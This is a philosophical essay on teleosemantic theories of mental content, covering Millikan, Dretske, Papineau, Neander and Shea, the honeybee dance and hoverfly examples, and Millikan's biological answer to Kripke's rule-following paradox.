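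Items with derived functions can also be defective. If the chameleon's mechanism misfires and turns the skin green on brown leaves, the green skin still has the function of hiding the animal, and fails to perform it. Derived functions are important for theories of thought because most beliefs are new in the way that the chameleon's pattern is. Nobody inherits the belief that the telephone bill is due, but the systems that form beliefs do have an evolutionary history. (Garson holds that learning and selection among neural structures can also give rise to functions directly.)

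### Do the definitions smuggle in meaning?

The ban on semantic and intentional terms applies to these definitions too, and several of their words seem to violate it. In Millikan's 1984 book, though, "copy" stands for a causal relation. One thing is a copy of another, roughly, if they share a feature and natural laws ensure that a difference in the original would have produced a matching difference in the copy. To "perform" F is to have F as an effect. Items belong to a "type" through descent, regardless of what anyone calls them. "Selection" does sometimes involve an animal choosing, as when a peahen prefers one mate to another, but Garson answers that mental states can be among the causes of a function without being what the function consists in.

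The derivation clause mentions proper functions, but it is recursive rather than circular, like the definition of an ancestor as a parent or a parent of an ancestor. A derived function always leads back, perhaps through several steps, to a mechanism that satisfies the copying clause. The clause also contains the word "normally", which here means "in accordance with a Normal explanation" and so depends on what happened in the past. If it meant "when things go right", the definition would be circular.

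This leaves "because" and "explains". Hilary Putnam argued in "Why There Isn't a Ready-Made World" (1982) that what people count as the cause of an event depends on their interests. When the valve on a pressure cooker sticks and the cooker explodes, people say the valve caused the explosion. They don't mention a small patch of the cooker's wall, although the cooker wouldn't have exploded if that patch had been a hole. If every explanation is like this, then whether pumping explains the survival of hearts depends on what somebody wants to know, and wanting to know something is a state with content. Garson agrees that teleosemantics would be circular if functions depended on anyone's goals or interests.

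But although interests affect which questions people ask and how much of the answer they want to hear, they don't determine whether a given factor made a difference. The stuck valve and the solid wall both contributed to the explosion, and the colour of the handle did not. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, makes a similar point about a red coat with a fur lining. The coat keeps her warm because of the fur, so the explanation can leave out the colour without any loss. An explanation of why there are hearts can likewise leave out the noise they make. Nor does anyone have to choose the question, as they do with causal-role functions, because the definition of a proper function fixes it as why items of a certain type survived and multiplied.

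A critic could press the point by arguing that explaining why there are hearts means explaining why there are hearts rather than something else, and that perhaps the person giving the explanation has to choose the alternative. Millikan herself thinks it hopeless to work out what human shoulders are good for by imagining people without them, because nothing settles what they would have instead. But a history of selection does settle the alternatives, because they were real organisms that lacked the trait and left fewer descendants.

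Interests might still affect which organisms count as competitors. An ecologist who studies the wolf population of Idaho, for example, uses a state border to pick out its members. Garson therefore uses a notion of population on which the members are individuals that affect one another's chances of surviving and reproducing. Whether they do so does not depend on where anyone draws a boundary.

The reply assumes, as Millikan admits, that there is a real difference between natural properties and artificial ones like grue, and between laws of nature and mere regularities. Putnam would not have accepted this metaphysical assumption, but anyone who rejects it must object to explanation in biology generally, not only to its use in a theory of content. A more specific worry is that several descriptions of the same success may all be objectively relevant. When bees followed a dance and the colony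 thrived, there was nectar at the end of the flight, and there was also sugar there. Both facts help explain why the bees survived, whoever is asking, and a theory of content may need to choose between them.

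## How functions are supposed to fix what a representation is about

A heart has a function, but it isn't about blood and can't be true or false. A teleosemantic theory therefore needs a rule for getting from functions to contents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it must also explain what makes a state a representation at all and what gives it its particular content. Most of the debate concerns content. Dretske and Neander look mainly at how an animal comes to produce a representation, while Millikan and Papineau focus on what happens when something uses it.

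### Dretske and the function of indicating

Dretske began with signs that cannot be wrong. In his sense, a state R *indicates* a condition C if C obtains and the probability of C given R is one. That probability has to be one only while certain background conditions hold, which he called channel conditions. For example, a fuel gauge indicates how full the tank is only while its wiring is sound.

Nothing can indicate what is not the case, so indication alone leaves no room for error. In 1986 Dretske therefore added function:

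R represents C if R has the function of indicating C.

Things don't always perform their functions, so R can now occur without C, and when it does, it misrepresents. The channel conditions play much of the role that Normal conditions play in Millikan's theory, since they are the conditions under which R is a reliable sign of C.

Dretske tested the rule on certain ocean bacteria that need water with little oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which line them up with the earth's magnetic field and so lead them down to the oxygen-poor sediment. If somebody holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim upwards and die. This seems to be misrepresentation if the magnetosomes' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen. But Dretske saw that one could equally well say their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, because they led earlier bacteria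 to safety by lining them up with it. On that description the magnetosomes make no mistake, since they still indicate the field's direction next to a bar magnet.

Philosophers call this the problem of *distal content*. Someone who sees a chair across the room represents the chair, not the light coming from it or the pattern on their retina, or they would not try to sit on it. Yet the chair affects them through the light and the retinal pattern. Giving the bacteria a light sensor as well would not help, because their inner state might then have the function of indicating *magnetic north or reduced light*. To solve the problem, Dretske required that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same distant thing, so that the state would have no fixed list of nearer signs to represent. This seems to rule out innate perceptual representations, and by 1988 he appears to have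 dropped it as a general requirement.

Indication is also too strict for many useful signals. If a deer bolts at every rustle, its alarm state usually occurs when there is no danger. It is hard to see how the alarm could have the function of occurring only when there is danger if no deer's alarm has ever done so. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, though he thinks the failure points towards a better theory. One alternative is to drop the requirement of reliability and look at what the alarm does for the deer.

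### Millikan's producers and consumers

On Millikan's theory, a representation stands between two systems that selection or learning has fitted to each other. The *producer* makes the representation and the *consumer* responds to it. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive for cover. The beaver that slaps is the producer and the beavers that dive are the consumers. Both systems can also belong to one animal, as when its visual system produces a state that its motor system uses. Millikan's rule is roughly this:

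R represents C if C is the condition to which R must correspond for its consumer to perform its function in the Normal way.

To apply the rule, a theorist identifies what selection favoured the consumer for doing, and then which correspondence between the signals and the world explains its past successes. This correspondence, called a *mapping rule*, assigns a condition to every signal in the system. A beaver's splash, for example, maps onto danger at the same place and time. If there is no danger, the splash is false and the beavers that dive waste their energy.

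Normal conditions have a larger role here than in Dretske's theory, because a signal's content is itself one of the Normal conditions for its consumer's success.

### The honeybee dance worked through

The honeybee has a more elaborate mapping rule. A forager that has found nectar runs forward in the hive while waggling its abdomen, loops back and does it again. The direction of the run corresponds to the direction of the nectar, and its duration to the distance. In an example of Millikan's, a dance 10° off the vertical corresponds to a good supply of nectar 10° off the direct line from the hive to the sun. In general:

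run at angle θ to the vertical, lasting time t → nectar at angle θ to the hive–sun line, at distance d(t)

Here d(t) is a distance that increases with t. The dancing forager is the producer, and the workers that follow the dance are the consumers. One of the workers' functions is to collect nectar. A Normal condition for their success is that there is nectar at the place the rule assigns to the dance, so the dance represents that there is nectar there.

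Suppose that the sun is due south, and that a forager's run points 10° to the right of vertical and lasts as long as runs for nectar 600 metres away. The rule gives a compass bearing of 190°, slightly west of south. If there is a good supply of nectar 600 metres from the hive on that bearing, the dance is correct, and the workers that follow it will find food if nothing else goes wrong. If the nectar is on a bearing of 220° instead, the same dance is false, even if the workers happen to find clover on the way.

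An experiment by Harald Esch and colleagues produced false dances of this kind. They trained foragers to fly through an eight-metre tunnel to a feeder beyond its far end. Scientific American reported that the workers that followed these foragers' dances set off in the right direction but flew too far. The researchers concluded that bees measure distance by how much the scene seems to move past them, and that the tunnel had made the flight seem longer than it was. The foragers were healthy and converted apparent motion into dancing just as their ancestors had. Their dances were still false under Millikan's mapping rule, because there was no food at the distance it assigned to them.

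Real dances are only roughly accurate. UC San Diego's *Bee Dancing Is Better with the Right Audience* (2026) describes experiments in which the precision of a forager's dance depended on which bees were attending to it. So the rule should probably assign each dance an area rather than an exact point, since earlier workers only had to get close enough to find the nectar.

Perhaps no bee has ever danced at exactly this angle for exactly this long. Papineau explains that the new dance would still have a derived function, because the whole system for signalling directions and distances was beneficial in the past. This is possible because changes in the dance match changes in the location. If the run turns by another 5°, so does the bearing of the nectar. Millikan requires every system of representations to have some such structure. With the beavers the requirement is almost empty, because the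 time and place of a splash stand for themselves, and Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, asks whether it explains anything. With the bees it does seem to explain how a limited number of past flights can fix the content of dances that no bee has yet performed.

The workers also need moderate weather and a visible sun, but the dance isn't about either. Several of Millikan's interpreters answer that a representation's content includes only conditions specific to it. Workers need moderate weather whichever dance they follow, but they need nectar on a bearing of 190° only when they follow this one. Withrington, in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, finds another answer in Millikan's 1984 book, where the conditions that fix content are those in the *least detailed* Normal explanation, which leaves out the background. The first answer seems safer because it doesn't depend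 on how much detail an explanation should contain.

### Beliefs and desires on Millikan's theory

A grocery list can set out what to buy or record what someone has bought. If it doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the shopping if the list was for buying, and in the list if it was a record. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, takes this example from Elizabeth Anscombe and calls the shopping list *directive* and the record *descriptive*. Beliefs are descriptive, while desires are directive because their function is to guide the systems that use them to bring about what would satisfy them. A bee dance is both at once, since it represents where the nectar is and where the workers should go.

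The rule for bee dances also covers beliefs. Suppose a woman believes that there is an umbrella in the hall closet. The consumers of her belief are the systems that make her decisions and draw her inferences. The belief can help her stay dry, other than by luck, only if there is an umbrella in the closet. The same condition must hold for the belief to help her work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella she borrowed. These uses have little else in common, which is a reason to think the belief represents that condition.

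A desire can be new, impossible to satisfy, or both. Millikan mentions the desire to climb Mount Everest backwards and the desire to square the circle, which nobody can satisfy. On her theory, such desires still have derived functions because the mechanisms that produced them have a history, as with the chameleon's unprecedented pattern. A desire that nobody can satisfy keeps its function, just as Joe's damaged gland keeps a function it can't perform.

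### Papineau's desire-first theory

In his earlier work Papineau explained desires first and then used them to explain beliefs:

1. The content of a desire is the effect that past selection favoured it for producing.
2. The content of a belief is the condition that guarantees that the actions based on it will satisfy the desires it acts with.

Selection here includes learning, in which an effect rewards the person who has the desire. Suppose a belief leads a hungry man to go to the fridge. His desire has the function of getting him food, and going to the fridge is guaranteed to get him food if there is food in it. He therefore believes that there is food in the fridge, and his belief is false if the fridge is empty.

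"Satisfy" is a semantic term, so Papineau's account of belief would be circular on its own. He avoids the circularity if he has already explained desire satisfaction in terms of selection. Objections to his account of desire therefore threaten his account of belief too.

Critics have found many desires that do not seem to fit. Suppose John wants to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree. Neither he nor his ancestors ever benefited from doing that. Selection also cannot have favoured the desire to commit suicide because it led to suicide, and a desire for sunny weather cannot make the sun shine.

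The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that Papineau could reply as he does to a similar problem about beliefs. Probably nobody had thought that old tables make good toothpicks before Papineau wrote it down as an example, but people already had the concepts of a table and a toothpick. Similarly, some basic desires and beliefs might get their contents directly from selection. The concepts in them would then have contents too, and people could recombine these concepts into desires with no selection history of their own. This isn't circular as long as the basic desires don't depend on the new ones. But a defender would have to show how selection for things like food and warmth could eventually provide a concept of a telephone. Papineau makes this somewhat easier by counting learning and non-genetic inheritance as forms of selection.

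Papineau's account of belief faces the problem that beliefs guide action only in combination. The man at the fridge also has beliefs about where the fridge is, where he is and what he can do. If any of these is false, he may get no food, so food in the fridge doesn't guarantee success after all. In 1993, Papineau answered this problem by applying the rule to whole sets of beliefs and then comparing sets that share a belief.

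For example, suppose the man believes that there is food in the fridge and that the fridge is in the kitchen. He goes to the kitchen, and succeeds if both beliefs are true. After moving house he again believes that there is food in the fridge, but now believes that the fridge is in the garage. He goes to the garage, and success requires food in the fridge and a fridge in the garage. The belief common to both sets contributes the condition common to both successes, which is that there is food in the fridge. (The theorist must be able to recognise the common belief by something other than its content, such as its physical form, or the comparison would take for granted what it is meant to explain.)

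This problem resembles the holism that Boghossian used against theories of optimal conditions. How people act on a belief depends on their other beliefs, and so does what they come to believe. But Papineau lets the other beliefs vary and looks for what stays the same, so he does not need a list of misleading beliefs to exclude.

Even if all of a person's beliefs are true, their actions may not succeed. John Perry pointed out that success also depends on things like gravity, about which the person may have no beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is unclear how Papineau should amend the rule. Millikan does not need true beliefs to guarantee success, because on her theory a belief's truth is only one of the Normal conditions for success, and others may fail. Papineau could say something similar, but he would then have to distinguish a belief's content from the background conditions,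 as Millikan must with the bees and the weather.

Some beliefs may be useful *because* they are false. Suppose most people overestimate their social standing, and selection favoured this because it makes them more enterprising. Papineau's rule might seem to imply that the belief "I have high status" is about having low status, since that is when the belief is useful. He replies that the belief has two functions, just as large earlobes might help with both hearing and keeping cool. One function is to raise self-esteem. The other, like that of beliefs in general, is to guide behaviour towards whatever the person currently wants, and only this function fixes its content. Someone who enters a popularity contest to win $100 because they believe they have high status will be disappointed if the belief is false. The reply is reasonable, but it means that a belief's usefulness fixes its content only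 after a theorist has separated guiding action from other benefits.

Papineau also used to doubt that animals without beliefs and desires had states with determinate contents. His 2016 theory drops the restriction. Suppose that a consumer responds to R with behaviour B, and that its specific function is to achieve an end E. Then:

R represents C if C is the condition that will ensure that B causes E.

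Vervet monkeys, for example, look up when they hear one kind of alarm call. Looking up helps them survive if an eagle is about, so the call represents an eagle. Beliefs and desires are a special case of this account. A desire for water is a consumer whose specific function is to get water into the body, and it fulfils that function even if the stomach then fails to absorb the water. Papineau says he changed his mind after appreciating what could be done with Neander's notion of a specific function. He now thinks that even the state that makes a frog snap at a fly has a single content. Other philosophers dispute this.

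Papineau accepts that a consumer interprets a representation, but he takes interpreting it to be acting in a way that suits a certain condition. The monkey that looks up doesn't also need a thought whose content the theory would then have to explain, so words like "use" and "consumer" need not presuppose somebody who understands the signal.

### Neander's response functions and Shea's task functions

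Neander returned to the causes of representations. In her terminology, a system *responds* to something when that thing causes it to do something else. Her theory covers only representations in the senses. Leaving aside a further requirement about similarity, R represents C on her theory if:

1. selection favoured the sensory system for producing R in response to C; and
2. if selection also favoured it for producing R in response to something nearer the senses, this was because doing so was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

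The second clause is her solution to the problem of distal content. A red tomato affects the visual system only through the light it reflects, so selection favoured responding to that light as well as to the tomato's colour. But the system responds to the colour by responding to the light, not the other way round, so the resulting state represents red and not a kind of light. Peter Schulte accepts the reasoning behind the clause but argues that the clause gives the wrong contents in some cases, perhaps including smell.

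Under Neander's rule, a state that represents red is in error when something that isn't red causes it, as can happen in illusions of colour contrast. Damage can also cause errors, as when a frog with an injured thalamus tries to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs. Normal conditions matter less in this theory because a state's content depends on which causes selection favoured responding to, not on everything that had to hold for the response to be useful. This is why Neander and Millikan disagree about whether a frog's prey signal represents food. Neander's rule cannot easily extend to all thoughts, because people can think about tomorrow even though tomorrow doesn't cause those thoughts.

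Shea's theory, from 2018, uses both causes and results. He begins with *task functions*, which are outcomes that a system produces robustly and that some process has stabilised. An outcome is robust if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not meet this requirement, but one that also closes them when the light changes just about does. The stabilising process may be natural selection, learning or the outcome's contribution to the survival of the system itself. (Shea also allows for functions that come from a designer.)

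The system must also contain components that stand in *exploitable relations* to the world. A component might correlate with something outside the system, or the relations among several components might match the relations among outside things, as with points on a map. Roughly, a component represents the condition whose relation to it explains how the system performs its task functions. If the component occurs when that condition does not hold, it misrepresents. In this account, the past occasions that stabilised the outcome take the place of Normal conditions.

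Shea had earlier suggested that Millikan's theory should also require simple representations to carry "correlational information", as Millikan recounts in a reply to him. His own theory does not require separate producers and consumers, which is an advantage when applying it to brains whose parts are densely connected. But some critics think its requirements are so weak that too many things count as representations.

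### Error without malfunction

Fodor called a theory *type 1* if it says that a representation's content is whatever can cause it in some special type of situation. Dretske's theory is arguably a type 1 theory. Type 1 theories face the dilemma about optimal conditions because the theorist has to describe the special situation.

Papineau's and Millikan's rules do not have this form. Papineau imagines that vervets give the eagle call at the slightest sign of an eagle, so that clouds and aeroplanes cause most of their calls. Selection could well favour monkeys that are usually wrong, because missing an eagle may be fatal and a false alarm only makes them glance upwards. The call would still represent eagles, because looking up helps only when there is one. A theorist therefore does not need to find conditions in which healthy vervets call only at eagles, and there may be none.

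Healthy creatures can go wrong in good conditions because the success of a biological device depends partly on things outside it. Millikan writes that "all biological devices are fallible devices, even when normal and healthy". When a guide misleads Neil about the currawong, his thought is still about magpies, because correspondence with magpies explains how such thoughts have helped the systems that use them. Millikan's rule does not rely on conditions in which Neil would think of magpies only when he saw one, so Boghossian's holism argument does not apply to it.

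A critic might point out that the bee dance is still guaranteed to be true if *all* the Normal conditions for the workers' success hold, and Millikan herself writes that belief-forming mechanisms produce true beliefs when the entire system functions properly. This guarantee is trivial, because the presence of nectar at the right place is one of the Normal conditions. The theorist identified that condition by explaining past successes, not by using the guarantee. *Meaning Lecture 8*, a set of university lecture notes on Millikan, compares this with finding out what a stomach does by looking at what happens next, when nutrients enter the blood, and not at the best conditions for chewing.

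Papineau answers the charge of circularity by saying that his theory concerns only the conditions for success and was never a way of sorting good causes from bad ones. The critics he is answering think that teleosemantics equates a state's truth condition with what would cause the state in "epistemically ideal conditions", which they say nobody can define without circularity. Because Papineau's theory is about success, Boghossian's classification of it as a theory of optimal conditions is also doubtful. A theory of that type needs a guarantee that beliefs formed in optimal conditions are true, whereas Papineau's earlier rule guarantees that true beliefs lead to success, which allows a healthy person to believe any number of falsehoods. Neander's theory is closer to the type that Boghossian attacked, but it covers only the senses, where background beliefs probably matter less.

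These theories still limit how much error is possible. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, considers the possibility that nothing is really coloured, so that experiences of colour are always mistaken in the same way. She argues that theories like Dretske's and Millikan's can hardly allow for this. If experiences of red helped people's ancestors to find fruit, then under Millikan's rule those experiences are correct when the property of the fruit that explains this success is present. Mendelovici takes this as a major consideration against such theories. Her objection concerns whether representations of a type were ever true on the occasions that led to selection, not what anyone would judge in good conditions, so it does not revive the charge of circularity.

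## Millikan's answer to the rule-following problem

Kripke's sceptic asked what makes it true that Jones means addition by "+" and not quaddition, a different function that gives the same answer for every sum she has ever done. Millikan replies in "Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox" that to mean to follow a rule is to have the purpose of following it. She argues that the purposes people represent to themselves in words or images rest on purposes they don't represent, which are biological, like the heart's purpose of pumping blood.

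### From rules to purposes

Kripke objected that dispositions provide no standard that an answer could fail to meet. He imagines a sign, "*", by which Jones means no function in particular. If somebody asks her for 3 * 4, she may pick a number at random, but if determinism is true there is still one number she would pick. So she has dispositions involving "*" as well as "+", yet none of her answers about "*" is right or wrong. For Millikan, the difference is that Jones has a purpose when she answers questions about "+", and people can fail to achieve their purposes whatever they are disposed to do.

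If Jones represents her purpose to herself, for example by thinking "I must add these", the sceptic can reinterpret that thought, just as he reinterpreted "count" as "quount". A represented purpose guides someone only if they also have the purpose of responding to the representation in one way rather than another. If they had to represent that purpose too, the same problem would recur. Millikan concludes that the most basic purposes must be *unexpressed*, meaning that nobody represents them.

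Fowke's master's thesis, *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Thinking about Thought* (2009), gives an everyday example. Competent swimmers stay afloat partly because they keep more air than usual in their lungs when they breathe out. Few of them have ever thought "do not exhale fully", but they don't conform to this rule by accident, because doing so helps them stay afloat.

A theory must still explain how purposely conforming to an unexpressed rule differs from merely happening to fit it, as Jones's past sums happen to fit quaddition. Millikan explains the difference by history. An animal has the biological purpose of conforming to a rule if its ancestors' conformity helps explain why the mechanism that produced it has survived. When the animal conforms to the rule in the Normal way, it displays a *competence*.

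### The hoverfly's rule

Millikan takes her main example from the biologists Collett and Land, who reported in 1978 on how male hoverflies chase females. Males of many species hover in one place for much of the day and dart after anything that might be a female, including pebbles and distant birds. Collett and Land shot projectiles past the males with a peashooter and filmed their responses. A male turned and accelerated roughly in the direction the projectile was moving, rather than towards it, on a course suited to intercepting a female. He chose this course when he first saw the target, and if the target reversed, he took about 90 milliseconds to react.

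A simple rule can produce such a course because female hoverflies are so alike. They are all about the same size, so a male first sees one at about 0.7 metres. They cruise at about 8 metres per second, and he accelerates at 30 to 35 metres per second squared. He therefore needs only the position of the target's image on his retina and the speed at which it is moving:

turn = image angle − (1/10 × angular velocity) ± 180°

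The image angle is in degrees from the centre of his view, and the angular velocity is in degrees per second. Suppose the image is 60° to his right and moving further right at 100° per second. Subtracting a tenth of 100 from 60 gives 50, and subtracting 180 from that gives −130, so he turns 130° to the left. (Adding 180 instead gives 230° to the right, which leaves him facing the same way.)

If a female's image did not move across his retina, she would be coming straight at him, and the rule would require him to turn his back on her. Subtracting a tenth of the image's angular speed adjusts the turn for a female who will pass to one side. At the standard distance and speed, a female whose image moves at 100° per second is flying at about 9° to the line between them, close to the 10° that the rule subtracts.

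The male has inherited a mechanism that survived partly because it made earlier males conform to this rule and so brought them to females. Conforming to the rule is therefore one of his biological purposes, even though he presumably doesn't consult an inner statement of it. A blind male has this purpose too, although he isn't disposed to conform. If the wind blows a male round to face the right way, his behaviour coincides with the rule but doesn't display a competence.

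Later research gives some reason to doubt that hoverflies follow exactly this rule. In *Hoverfly (Eristalis tenax) pursuit of artificial targets*, Thyselius, Ogawa and colleagues (2023) filmed males chasing beads in a one-metre indoor cube. How sharply the males turned at the start of a chase did not depend on the bead's apparent size or the speed of its image. In the field, females often fly much more slowly than 8 metres per second. The males rarely touched the smaller beads, and Thyselius and colleagues suggest that males may follow a female until she lands rather than catch her in the air. But the flies were crowded, chased few beads, and flew more slowly than wild ones do in pursuit, so their behaviour outdoors may differ.

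If the rule is wrong, Millikan needs a new example but can keep her argument, because a male's purpose would be to conform to whichever rule did explain his ancestors' success. This does mean that biologists could be mistaken about what a hoverfly is supposed to do, even after watching many healthy ones.

### The quoverfly

The sceptic can now invent a rival to the hoverfly rule. The *quoverfly* rule is the same, except that the male should stay where he is if the image is moving in a certain direction at between 500° and 510° per second. For an image at 60° moving in that direction at 505° per second, the hoverfly rule requires a turn of 170.5° and the quoverfly rule requires no turn.

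In one of Millikan's two versions of the case, no female has ever approached a male in a way that produced an image in the gap. Every successful chase so far then fits both rules, just as all of Jones's past sums fit both addition and quaddition. But conforming to the quoverfly rule does not explain why the males caught females. We can drop the exception for the gap from the explanation without making it any worse, just as we can drop the colour of the fur-lined coat, and this leaves the hoverfly rule.

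In the other version, every normal male has a blind spot for images in the gap because of how his nervous system is built. The quoverfly rule then fits what all healthy males are disposed to do, as well as everything their ancestors did. A simple dispositional theory would have to accept it as their rule. Millikan rejects it because staying put in the gap never helped any male to mate. A male that keeps hovering when a female passes at one of these speeds is failing to do what he is supposed to do, and so would every other healthy male.

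A critic might object that in this version the gap does help to explain past successes, since males caught females only when the image was outside it. But males also caught females only when the wind was not too strong. In both cases the explanation includes a condition that a male needs to conform to the rule, though that condition need not be part of the rule.

With a different history, the exception would have been part of the rule. Suppose that a wasp that hunts hoverflies produces images moving at just these speeds, and that males survived because they stayed still when it passed. Staying still would then have helped to preserve the mechanism, so these males would have the purpose of following the quoverfly rule. They might behave exactly like the males with the blind spot, so a theory based only on dispositions cannot explain why they would be doing what they are supposed to do while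 the males with the blind spot would be failing.

### Proximal and distal rules

The rule about turning is *proximal*, because it concerns what happens at the surface of the fly's own body. Males conform to it as a means of conforming to a *distal* rule, one about things further away, which Millikan states as "If you see a female, catch it". A healthy male nearly always conforms to the proximal rule, but he conforms to the distal rule much less often, because that also depends on the wind, the female's speed and perhaps her willingness. Conforming to the distal rule is still one of his purposes, just as reaching an ovum is a purpose of sperm even though they rarely succeed.

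Males' behavior also coincides very reliably with what Millikan calls the "overkill rule", which is to dart after any passing object that takes up about half a degree of the visual field. But males don't have the purpose of following this rule, because chasing birds and pebbles never helped a hoverfly to reproduce. A male that sets off after a bird is conforming to his proximal rule, but he is chasing a bird only by accident.

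Millikan uses this distinction to explain how words relate to the world. Michael Dummett and Hilary Putnam had argued that understanding a sentence is a practical ability to respond to experiences and to other sentences. They concluded that the rules that make sentences true must concern conditions speakers can recognise. She replies that an ability can have a distal purpose. For example, the rule for speakers who have some reason to mention the weather in Atlanta is to say "It is snowing in Atlanta" when, and only when, it is snowing there. Looking out of the window is a proximal means of conforming to this rule.

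People can therefore mean the same thing by a sentence even if they rely on different evidence for it. A male housefly pursues a female by tracking her and a male hoverfly does so by plotting an interception course, but they have the same distal rule. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, cannot have relied on the same evidence as most speakers of English, and Millikan asks whether anyone would conclude that she did not really speak it. In these terms, Neil's mistake about the magpie was a failure to conform to a distal rule.

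### The rat and the soap

Unlike the hoverfly's rule, a rule for using "+" is not inherited, so Millikan turns to an animal that learns. If a rat becomes ill within a few hours of eating something, it avoids anything with that taste from then on. It does not avoid food that only looks the same or is in the same place, or the nesting material it was dragging home before it became ill. So rats seem to have a specialised mechanism whose proximal rule is, roughly, "If illness follows eating something, do not eat anything with that taste again." This serves the distal rule "Do not eat poisonous substances."

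Suppose a rat eats soap and becomes ill. The general rule and this fact together entail that the rat must not eat what tastes like soap, so avoiding that taste is now one of its biological purposes. This is a derived function, like that of the chameleon's new pattern, and the rat has it even if no rat has ever become ill after eating soap before. Similarly, a hoverfly with an image at 60° has the purpose of turning by 130°, even if no fly has ever had to make exactly that turn.

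A derived purpose need not be useful. The soap may have been harmless and the rat made ill by an infection, but the rat must still avoid soap to conform to the general rule. If it had eaten corn before the infection, it would acquire the purpose of avoiding corn, even if it would starve with nothing else to eat.

A derived purpose also doesn't have to be one that most people would call natural. Millikan imagines a circus poodle that has learned to ride a bicycle for its dinner. Its ancestors never rode bicycles, but they did learn new skills to get food. The poodle is using the same mechanisms, so it balances on purpose, although any laughter it gets from the audience may be accidental.

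### From the rat to "plus"

Human learning is far more flexible than a rat's, but Millikan argues that it must still depend on a finite number of inborn mechanisms with biological functions. She calls the rules they serve "*Homo sapiens* rules". If ordinary human intentions were not among the purposes these mechanisms serve, belief, desire, inference and concept formation would produce intentions only as an accidental by-product of doing something else. She asks what that something else could be.

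Jones's case would then resemble the rat's. She inherits very general mechanisms for forming concepts. At school she meets the plus sign, worked examples and corrections. The rules that govern the inherited mechanisms, together with this experience, give her a derived purpose for how she responds to "+". Others with similar equipment and training have the same purpose, so Jones means the same thing by "+" as they do. Smith, who always forgets to carry, had that training too. If it gave her the purpose of adding, 28 is a wrong answer to 19 + 19, however firmly she is disposed to give it.

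Millikan does not describe the rules by which training in arithmetic gives someone the purpose of adding. She expects them to be extremely abstract and thinks discovering them is a job for psychologists.

People kept asking Millikan how she knows that the purpose is to add and not to quadd. She replies that if everyone meant quus by "plus", then "plus" would mean quus, and we would state this by saying "we all mean plus", which is what she said. This is correct, but the sceptic can accept it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke says that nobody who uses language can coherently doubt that "plus", as they now use it, denotes plus. The sceptic denies that any fact makes this so, and Millikan needs her account of purposes to answer that.

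Fowke argues that the story also leaves out part of what Kripke wanted. Kripke says that the fact about what Jones means must show how she is justified in answering 125, and he thinks she knows directly what she means. But Jones may know nothing about the evolution of human learning. Fowke concludes that Millikan may have explained what it is to think about addition, but has not explained how people know they are thinking about it.

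Millikan denies that the fact that determines what Jones means must be open to her inspection. She takes Wittgenstein to have shown that nothing in consciousness determines how someone is to use it, so introspection could not be enough. She also points out that if Kripke's main worry had been that nothing *before the mind* determines meaning, no one would have thought that dispositions could remove it. As lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out, Kripke and Millikan agree that people mean plus for "external" reasons. Jones can know how to walk without knowing how her muscles work, and perhaps she can know what she means without knowing why she means it. But Fowke is right that her knowledge of what she means needs its own explanation.

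### The assumption about natural properties

Millikan excludes the quoverfly rule because it contains an unnecessary exception. But whether a rule seems to contain an exception can depend on the language used to state it. If a language had a single word, "quurn", for doing what the quoverfly rule requires, its speakers could state that rule by saying "quurn". To state the hoverfly rule, they would have to say "quurn, except between 500° and 510° per second, when you should turn".

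So the exception has to be a real complication and not just an effect of the words people use. To claim this, Millikan needs her assumption that natural properties really differ from artificial ones like grue. She is explaining what meaning consists in, not how people find out about it, so she does not try to solve Nelson Goodman's puzzle about how anyone can *know* that emeralds are green and not grue.

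The assumption does not make her theory circular, since a property can be natural whether or not anyone means anything. But if natural properties are available, the sceptic's opponent may not need biology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Lewis proposed in 1983 that the best interpretation of a speaker assigns the most natural meanings that fit how they use their words. On this view, adding large numbers continues what the speaker did before, while quadding them is doing something different, so quaddition is "worse by a disjunction". James Shaw has more recently defended a related view that relies on ordinary notions of regularity and uniformity instead of Lewis's metaphysics.

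Smith's sums suggest why history might still be needed. Addition without carrying is a regular rule that treats every column alike. It is arguably simpler than ordinary addition, and it fits all of Smith's answers. If only naturalness and her answers mattered, they would seem to favour the hypothesis that she means addition without carrying and never makes a mistake, though Lewis allows for other constraints on interpretation that might rule this out. On Millikan's account, Smith's training explains why she is supposed to carry, and the assumption about natural properties is needed only to exclude rules with arbitrary exceptions.

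### Numbers that nobody will ever add

Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, gives a version of the finitude problem that seems especially hard for a theory based on selection. He calls numbers too large for anyone to grasp *inaccessible*, and calls a function *quus-like* if it agrees with addition up to some inaccessible number and then diverges, perhaps by always giving 5. The sums and dispositions of everyone who has ever lived fit infinitely many quus-like functions as well as they fit addition.

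He takes an example from Edward Stabler, in which a plain wire is supposed to transmit as many electrical pulses as it receives. The wire computes the identity function, which returns whatever number it is given. Suppose that it fails after 57 pulses. Someone could say that it computed the identity function until it broke, or that it computed another function, "Bent", which gives x for every x below 58 and 0 for 58 and above, and so never went wrong. Which description is correct depends on which conditions count as normal for the wire, and its designer's intentions settle that.

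Nobody designed Jones's brain, so Boghossian expects teleosemanticists to offer biologically normal conditions instead. He replies briefly that it is hard to see how evolution could be sensitive to what people are disposed to do with numbers that the laws of nature put beyond their reach.

This argument needs more support, because Millikan doesn't claim that selection favoured any response to such numbers. In the first version of the hoverfly case, selection never favoured any response to an image at 505° per second either. The males' rule covers that speed because the explanation of their success in other cases contains no exception for it.

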